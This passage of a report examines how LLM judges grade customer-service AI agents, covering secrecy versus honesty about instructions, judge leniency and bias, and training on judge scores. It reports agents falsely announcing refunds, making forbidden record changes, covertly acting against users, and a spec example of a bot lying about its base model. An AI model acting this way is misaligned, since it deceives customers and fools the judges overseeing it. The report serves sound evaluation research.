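Even a rule this specific leaves some cases open to dispute. A message giving a delivery van's coordinates reveals where the driver is, even if it doesn't mention the driver. "Sam is at 14 Mill Lane" contains no coordinates and so arguably complies, but a stranger could use it to find exactly where Sam is. A rule against revealing "where an employee is" would cover both messages, but code could no longer check it by looking for coordinates.

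### Confidentiality, honesty and reasons

The customer with the stove will probably ask why she can't have a refund, and perhaps whether the agent has instructions about it. The agent could reply in several ways:

- It can give the reason: "Your account has a high fraud score."
- It can withhold the reason: "I can't go into how we decide this, but you can ask for a review by phone."
- It can invent a reason: "Our refund system is down today."
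- It can deny having instructions: "No, I don't have any rules about refunds."

A judge that scores only disclosure would pass all but the first. It might even rate the invented reason above the honest refusal, because the invented reason hides the fraud score better. The shop therefore needs a separate question about whether the agent said anything false about its instructions or its reasons.

The customer has an interest in knowing the reason. If her score is high because a previous tenant at her address committed fraud, she can correct the mistake only if she knows about it. The shop also has an interest in secrecy, because people who know the threshold can stay just under it. Withholding the score but offering a review seems a fair compromise, and a rubric could include a check that the agent told her how to challenge the decision. But if the reason is an ordinary one, such as the 60-day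 limit, the agent should state it.

The October 2025 Model Spec takes mostly the same approach. Under it, a model should refuse rather than lie when someone asks about confidential instructions. The model also shouldn't follow an instruction without saying so if that would mislead the user, unless the instruction is marked as confidential. In one example, a company allows only metric units and a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles. The model should say that it can't answer in miles and then give the distance in kilometres. An answer that ignores the request for miles is a violation, and so is a refusal that doesn't give the distance.

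The same version allows lying as a last resort, for instance when even a refusal would reveal information the instructions explicitly mark as confidential. It also gives the example of a bot called Fred, whose developer tells it to hide that it is based on GPT-4. When a user asks what Fred is based on, the compliant answer is "I'm not sure, I'm just a bot named Fred." This is untrue, since Fred's instructions include that information. OpenAI adds that a company that uses a model to mislead people may be breaking OpenAI's usage policies.

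In the OpenAI Podcast's *Inside the Model Spec* (2026), the researcher Jason Wolfe said that OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec to rank honesty above confidentiality. He explained that early versions made a company's instructions confidential by default. In controlled tests, a model trying to follow such instructions while keeping them secret might covertly act against what the user had asked for.

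On the same day in March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) described truthfulness as a default that explicit instructions can override. The two statements are compatible if a direct instruction to lie can permit a lie but a request for secrecy can't. On that reading, "don't mention the fraud score" would not allow the agent to falsely claim that the refund system is broken. A shop can avoid the question by writing "never give a false reason" in its own policy. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in an August update to the Model Spec, and none of them concerns confidential instructions.

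There is little evidence on how well models follow this guidance. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each with a rubric. GPT-5 Thinking scored each reply five times from 1 to 7, using the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric. A reply counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. Overall compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%.

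Those rates cover the whole document, from tone to dangerous requests. The 596 conversations test 225 points, or fewer than three per point, so even a model that always revealed its instructions could get a high overall score. The conversations also show everyday use, in which no users try to trick the model.

*SpecEval* (2025) compares models with the specifications their developers published. Its main analysis uses the same model to write the replies and to judge them. This is a good way to check whether a developer's model and document are consistent, but a model that wrongly treats a paraphrase as allowed when replying may make the same mistake when judging.

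## How often judges are wrong about policy rules, and in which direction

A judge can fail good conversations, which wastes reviewers' time, or pass bad ones, which leaves the company unaware of them. Studies of service agents have found both errors, sometimes in the same model under different prompts.

### Forbidden changes in polite conversations

Im measured both kinds of error. Two OpenAI models, gpt-4.1 and gpt-4.1-mini, acted as agents on 90 airline and retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*. Repeated runs, with and without safeguards on the agents' changes, produced 2,160 conversations. A gpt-4.1-mini judge read the messages and tool calls, but not the policy or the gold annotation, and returned pass or fail.

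The judge was consistent with itself but agreed with final-state grading in only 56.2% of conversations. When the two disagreed, the judge was almost always more lenient. It passed 929 of the 1,007 conversations that final-state grading failed, and failed only 17 that final-state grading passed.

To find out which grader was right, Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations. They decided whether the agent had handled the request correctly, complied with the policy, and been right to change the records or leave them alone. On the first question, the judge's false-pass rate was 39.9% and its false-fail rate was 1.8%, both weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

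The paper defines the false-pass rate as a share of the conversations that people marked as failing, but its figures are consistent only if the rate is a share of all conversations. People marked an estimated 43% of all conversations as failing, so the judge caught fewer than one in ten of the failures, which is worse than the reported rate suggests. The judge agreed with the human labels 58.4% of the time, compared with 56.8% for a judge that passed every conversation.

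In 11 of the labelled conversations, people confirmed that the agent had changed records when it should have changed nothing. The politely handled airline cancellation was an error of this kind. The judge passed all 11, with or without the policy in its prompt. Im had shortened the longest transcripts, but the judge still passed 10 of the 11 when it was given the full transcripts.

The judge also missed cases where the agent should have made a change but didn't. In one retail run, a faulty safeguard rejected an order change five times, although the customer was entitled to it, and the conversation ended without the change being made. The conversation was polite, and the judge passed it.

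Im also tried a program that, without using a model, checks whether the task called for a change to the records and whether one occurred. It caught all 11 forbidden changes, but it could not have missed any, because a conversation counted among the 11 only if it contained an unexpected change. The 53 conversations in which people thought the decision about the records was wrong allow a fairer comparison. The program caught 24 of them, final-state grading caught 40, and the gpt-4.1-mini judge caught between 6 and 9, depending on its input.

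Stronger judges behaved differently. The table shows the results when each judge read the full transcripts.

| Judge | Policy in the prompt | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Fully correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1-mini | No | 10 | 1 |
| gpt-4.1-mini | Yes | 11 | 0 |
| gpt-4.1 | No | 9 | 4 |
| gpt-4.1 | Yes | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | 0 | 40 |

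Without the policy in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with people about whether the agent had handled the request correctly in 73.7% of conversations, and it made about as many false passes as false fails. With the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also failed most of the good conversations, and its agreement with people fell to 58.0%. A company can't assume that judges are lenient, because adding one document to the prompt can change the direction of their errors.

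Some of those 40 failures may be defensible. The two labellers agreed to count a conversation as compliant with the policy if its final state was, even if the agent had made mistakes and corrected them. An agent that cancelled an order before getting an explicit yes could therefore count as compliant, although the policy forbids it. A judge that applied the policy literally would be right to fail that agent.

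Even with this criterion, the labellers' kappa was only 0.31. Always answering "compliant" would have matched 68.8% of their final labels. The four evaluators in the main comparison matched between 59.5% and 67.2%, and Sol with the policy matched 46.0%.

The study shows that a judge can overlook a serious fault in a pleasant conversation, but it doesn't measure compliance with speech rules, because its criterion depends on the final state. The sample is also small, and both labellers worked at the same organisation.

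### Confident claims of success

Agents also tell customers that they have done things they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) describes an airline agent that announces a $686 refund that isn't in the database. Advani examined 9,876 recorded *τ²-Bench* conversations by agents from eight model families. Of the 1,730 that failed, 616 ended with the agent claiming success.

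Advani tested whether five judge models, using five different prompts, could tell these false successes from real ones. The judges were scored by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random real one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64, and giving that judge the full task specification didn't improve its score.

The agents' closing messages seem to cause some of the judges' errors. When Advani removed the last message, four of the five judges did better, though most of them only slightly. Three judges also rated failed conversations as more complete when the agent used words such as "successfully" than when it admitted failure. The gap was 0.27 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1.

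Some gap is reasonable, since an agent's admission that it failed is good evidence that it did. Advani calls the judges "systematically anti-correlated with truth" on this comparison, which is too strong because both groups of conversations had failed. But the result still means an agent can score better by lying about a refund than by admitting that it couldn't issue one.

A judge asked to find faults may be stricter than one asked whether the agent succeeded. In *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026), evaluators built on language models had to identify the step where a run went wrong, and they reported a faulty step in 72% to 86% of 29 failed retail runs. The test included no successful runs, so an evaluator that reported a fault in every run would have scored 100%.

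### Violations planted turn by turn

*COMPLIBENCH* has 318 simulated conversations in airline, healthcare and insurance contact centres, with an average of 16.6 turns and 3.7 violations each. Yang and colleagues planted the violations, so they knew where each one was. For every agent turn, the judge has to name the rule that governs it and say whether the agent broke that rule.

The table gives the results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3-8B, a small model the researchers trained for the task. A judge gets credit for a compliant turn only if it names the right rule and finds no violation, but it gets credit for catching a violation even if it names the wrong rule. It gets credit for a conversation only if it gets both the rule and the verdict right on every turn.

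| Judge | Domain | Compliant turns correct | Violations caught | Whole conversations correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Healthcare | 93% | 78% | 28% |
| GPT-5 | Insurance | 92% | 84% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | Airline | 92% | 81% | 47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Healthcare | 92% | 95% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Insurance | 92% | 95% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Airline | 88% | 91% | 49% |
| Small trained judge | Healthcare | 87% | 89% | 46% |
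| Small trained judge | Insurance | 89% | 87% | 39% |
| Small trained judge | Airline | 89% | 89% | 51% |

GPT-5 gets most healthcare turns right but only 28% of the conversations, because errors on single turns add up. If its errors were independent, it would get only about 14% of the conversations right, so the errors must cluster in some conversations.

The small judge beats GPT-5 on whole conversations in all three domains, but it beats Gemini 3 Pro only on airline conversations, the kind it was trained on. These results only partly support Yang and colleagues' claim that it outperforms leading models.

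All these judges would probably do better on ordinary violations, because the researchers kept a planted violation in the benchmark only if an LLM judge had missed it. The results therefore don't estimate how many violations the judges would miss in a company's real transcripts.

The researchers also read GPT-5's mistakes and concluded that it was too lenient on violations and too strict on compliant turns. The evidence of leniency is good. In 180 of 256 missed violations, GPT-5 matched the turn to the wrong rule, often one the agent's behaviour satisfied. In another 41, it accepted a poor substitute for what the rule required, such as continuing the conversation instead of transferring the customer to a human. In 33, it overlooked important evidence, such as the agent's failure to ask for a document.

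There is less evidence that judges are too strict. In 119 of the 208 errors on compliant turns, the judge named the wrong rule, which doesn't necessarily mean it found a violation. In the paper's example, GPT-5 matched a polite goodbye to the rule about transferring callers but correctly found no violation.

In 25 other cases, GPT-5 really was too strict, for instance by demanding exact wording when the rule allowed a paraphrase. In 25 more, it made reasoning errors, such as inventing a requirement that one step follow another. It also failed an insurance agent for not asking whether a customer wanted documents by email or text message, although the customer had just asked for them by email.

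These results don't show how well judges detect a lack of empathy, because the researchers planted no breaches of the benchmark's empathy rule. The scoring would also need to change to cover empathy, because each turn has only one governing rule. A turn that follows the right step coldly would need two verdicts, one for the step and one for empathy.

### Stricter judges in voice conversations

*LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (Singh, Purwar and Srivastava, 2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human judges on 242 retail and telecom conversations. Three people scored the conversations, and the table uses the scores of the one the researchers chose as the baseline.

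| What the graders measured | Telecom: person | Telecom: GPT-4.1 | Telecom: GPT-5 | Retail: person | Retail: GPT-4.1 | Retail: GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn efficiency | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Confirmation recall | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Safety recall | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Irreversible actions taken only after explicit confirmation | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
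| Goal reached after a speech-recognition error | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.46 |

The judges' averages were fairly close to the person's for efficiency and confirmation recall, but much lower for safety. Under Singh and colleagues' definitions, a higher safety score means that the agent more often got confirmation before an irreversible action. This implies that the judges were stricter than the person about safety, although the paper concludes that people were stricter. In telecom, the person thought the agent had got confirmation almost every time, while the judges thought it had about a fifth of the time. The judges were more lenient than the person about whether the agent had reached the customer's goal after mishearing something.

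The wording of the rubric may greatly affect judges' scores. "Confirmation recall" and "safety recall" have nearly the same definition, which is the number of confirmations the agent asked for divided by the number it should have asked for. Yet in telecom, both judges scored the first above 0.9 and the second at about 0.2. Singh and colleagues suggest that the judges were inconsistent about risky requests that the agent passed to a human, sometimes crediting the agent for caution and sometimes penalising it for not finishing the task.

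The researchers ran the agent with no description of the user, with a fixed description, and with one that the system updated during the conversation. The judges' scores were usually too high or too low by similar amounts in all three set-ups, with some large exceptions. In retail conversations with the updated description, GPT-4.1's scores imply that about 97% of the agent's clarifying questions were necessary, while GPT-5's imply 25%. The person's score was 48%. A shop checking whether its agent asks too many questions could therefore find a serious problem or little to no problem, depending on which judge it used.

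These scores are averages over many conversations, so two graders with the same average may still disagree about individual conversations. Some of the human averages for confirmations are above 1, which is impossible for a proportion, so the counts probably contain mistakes.

### Position, length and self-preference

Some errors come from features of the text unrelated to the rule. *Position bias* is a judge's tendency to favour the reply in a particular place when comparing two. Researchers detect it by swapping the replies and checking whether the verdict changes. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) did this with 419 pairs of replies in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*. The smallest of their eight judges changed 32% of its verdicts, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models.

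A judge that scores one transcript at a time can't be biased by the order in which two transcripts are shown. A company that compares two versions of its agent side by side should run each comparison in both orders, and could count it as a tie if the verdict changes.

*Length bias* occurs when a judge treats a longer reply as a better one. Yang, Hou and Yang added harmless padding to replies, and their measure of the padding's influence was 0.55 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), judges that scored exam answers against a detailed rubric showed no length bias. A specific rubric may protect against this bias because it defines what the extra words have to contain.

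In customer service, length may even count against an agent. Ng and colleagues compared scores with the total number of words an agent wrote, allowing for differences between agents and complaints. Scores tended to be lower when the agent wrote more, especially scores for how it treated the customer. The judge may have given lower scores because of length, but agents may also write more when a conversation is already going badly.

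*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favour text from its own model or model family. The judge may prefer its own style, or it may react to a label that names the author. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) separates these two causes by having ten models score each other's work with and without labels. On a seven-point scale, the displayed label changed scores by 0.47 points, while the true author changed them by 0.08, which was not statistically significant.

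*GAUGE* (Bodhwani, Tran and Wei, 2026) found that judges favoured service agents from their own model family by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale. Removing model names from transcripts is easy but may not be enough to prevent this, so it is safer to use a judge from a different provider than the agent's.

Judges also differ in how strict they are overall. Of the five judges used by Laskar and colleagues, Gemma-4-31B gave the highest average scores on every part of the rubric, from communication to guardrails. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found differences of up to 219 points among twelve judges that marked Brazilian exam essays on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56.

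### Tone and substance

A judge could score an agent higher on substance because its tone is polite, or higher on tone because the outcome is good. Psychologists call this a *halo effect*. A shop could test for it with four versions of one conversation, combining a polite or rude tone with a correct or wrong refund. Changing the tone shouldn't change the judge's verdict on the refund, or vice versa.

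*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists the first kind of spillover as a bias, warning that a judge may mistake polite wording for quality. A preliminary test by Advani comes close to measuring this. When Advani reworded agents' honest admissions of failure as confident claims of success, about 20% to 25% of verdicts changed. The rewording also changed what the agents claimed, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of tone.

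A judge may still be misled even when it can check the records. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checked a database itself and confirmed that the agent had moved all 200 rows correctly, but still failed the run after reading a false assessment from a supposed expert. Its score was 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the false assessment.

There is some evidence that people rate manner and outcome separately. Bodhwani and colleagues had three people rate 150 conversations for satisfaction, respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return. None of these ratings was closely related to whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed the task in 57.5% of the conversations that people found satisfying, almost exactly the failure rate in the whole sample. But raters who don't know whether the agent completed the task can't be influenced by it, so this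 doesn't show that people would ignore an outcome they could see.

Two judges matched the human satisfaction ratings closely, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.83. A company could therefore validate its judge against such ratings and still learn almost nothing about whether its agent does its job.

Rubrics are sometimes designed so that the outcome decides a score that seems to be about manner. The scorecard in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* has a question about the customer's experience. The agent gets a "yes" if the customer shows no dissatisfaction at the end, even when the agent showed no empathy. The woman who cancelled her tent didn't complain, so "Happy camping!" would probably pass.

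Sales are no better a substitute for a tone score. In 60 sales conversations with human agents, *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.18 between judged empathy and whether the conversation led to a sale, which could easily be due to chance.

*LLM Judges as Raters* leaves open whether judges are more prone to halo effects than people. Its first comparison suggested that they were at least as prone as trained markers. But when judges and people marked essays with the same rubric, no judge showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected of the two human markers.

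*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that a judge's verdict on one criterion can also shift depending on which others it considers at the same time, even though the reply is unchanged. In its main experiments, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has the judge consider one criterion at a time to avoid halo effects. This takes more work, since a transcript with ten speech rules needs ten separate verdicts.

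### Training agents on judge scores

Training an agent on a judge's scores makes whatever the judge rewards more common, including conduct it rewards by mistake. Suppose an agent tries to issue a refund and the tool returns an error. Judges like those Advani tested would tend to score "I've refunded your card" higher than "I couldn't process the refund", so training on their scores would favour the lie. This is a prediction from the judges' scores, since Advani didn't train any agents on them.

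Speech rules carry the same risk. If a judge treats every apology as empathy, an agent trained on that judge's scores will probably apologise more, whether or not it attends to the customer's problem. The score would then rise without any improvement in the service and become less useful for comparing agents.

Bodhwani and colleagues give a similar warning about training agents to raise satisfaction scores, but they didn't test it. They did test using a judge to choose between agents, as a company might. Their main judge was given the policy-related instructions, the customer's goal and the full transcript with its tool calls. It ranked 25 agent versions in almost the same order as the benchmark's own score, with a correlation of 0.94.

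Close comparisons were much less reliable. When two agents' benchmark scores differed by less than 0.1, the judge ranked the worse one higher 31% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 12% to 50%. A company that keeps improving its agent in small steps will mostly make close comparisons.

Developers often train with a *reward model*, which gives each reply a single score. Yang and colleagues tested nine of these models on *COMPLIBENCH*. The best recognised only about 60% of compliant turns and caught about half the violations, which is little better than guessing. This may be because the models learned from people's preferences between single replies rather than from long conversations with rules.

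Judge scores can still guide improvements. Gupta and colleagues used them at Nubank to drop weak versions of a card-delivery agent before testing the others on customers. Versions in which the judges found fewer faults also did better with customers. The best version raised the company's customer-recommendation score by 37 points, and the share of customers who didn't need a human rose by 29 percentage points.

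Here people read the judges' findings and then changed the agent's instructions and tools, so the model didn't learn directly from the scores. Much of the gain may have come from the tools, because the first version could only search help pages and transfer customers to a human. With the live results, the company could also notice if its judges were rewarding the wrong things.

A company that trains its agent on judge scores could keep some human-labelled conversations out of training. If the judge's scores keep rising but people's ratings of new conversations don't, the agent is probably learning to get higher scores without handling conversations better.

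### Measured gains from the remedies

The table shows how much several changes improved judging in tests. The rows use different tasks and measures, so the gains aren't directly comparable.

| Change | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training Qwen3-8B on labelled violations (Yang and colleagues) | Planted violations caught | 26% to 32% | 87% to 89% |
| Rewriting four narrow rubrics (Gupta and colleagues) | Agreement with human labels | 58% to 78% | 73% to 89% |
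| Replacing gpt-4.1-mini with GPT-5.6 Sol, without the policy (Im) | Agreement with people on task success | 60% | 74% |
| Taking a majority of five votes from one small judge (Yang, Hou and Yang) | Correct choice between two replies | 46% | 48% |

The trained judge, Qwen3-8B, improved most. It got less than 2% of whole *COMPLIBENCH* conversations right before training and 39% to 51% afterwards. It learned from 1,400 airline examples with explanations by GPT-5, but the improvement carried over to healthcare and insurance. However, the same process generated the training and test conversations, so real transcripts may be harder. To train a judge of empathy, a company would also need many replies that people agree are cold.

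Rewriting a rubric is cheaper. At Nubank, it produced gains of 3 to 20 percentage points, with the smallest on the question about concise replies. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* found that removing detailed rubrics inflated the scores and made the judges disagree more. But a better rubric can't correct errors caused by missing evidence.

Adding judges to a panel helps less than one might expect, because judges tend to fail on the same conversations. In the tests by Yang, Hou and Yang, the correlation between errors in repeated votes was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges, where 1 means identical errors. Panels that mixed different models also did worse than they would have with independent errors.

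Letting two judges debate produced larger changes. The smallest judge's accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points when it debated with a much stronger one, but a company could use the stronger judge alone. The researchers' program sometimes substituted a default verdict when it couldn't read a judge's answer, and they didn't keep the records needed to rule this out as a cause of the gain.

Human review is the usual last resort, and its value depends on which conversations people read. Advani built a simple detector that looks for word patterns common in false successes. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on new tasks, compared with 0.64 for the best judge. Combining a detector with a judge raised the score only slightly, from 0.834 to 0.855.

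Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of conversations for review, the detector caught 72% of the false successes and the judge only 13%. That comparison is unfair to the judge. The reported figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the detector's test set but nearly half of the judge's, so even a perfect judge that flagged 10% of conversations would have caught only about a fifth of them.

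Half of the detector's flags were false alarms, so someone still has to read the conversations. It also worked less well in new settings, scoring about 0.69 when trained on airline conversations and tested on retail ones, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised the score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A similar detector might find leaked instructions or stock sales phrases, but it might miss coldness, which has no fixed vocabulary.

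Reviewers in the voice-agent study took about 24 to 36 minutes per conversation, or 10 to 15 conversations in a six-hour day. They were also tracing speech-recognition errors and comparing voice with text, so checking one speech rule should be much faster. Even at five minutes each, reviewing a tenth of a shop's 1,000 daily conversations would take more than eight hours. The shop should also have people read a small random sample of the conversations its judge passed, since false passes never appear among the flagged ones.
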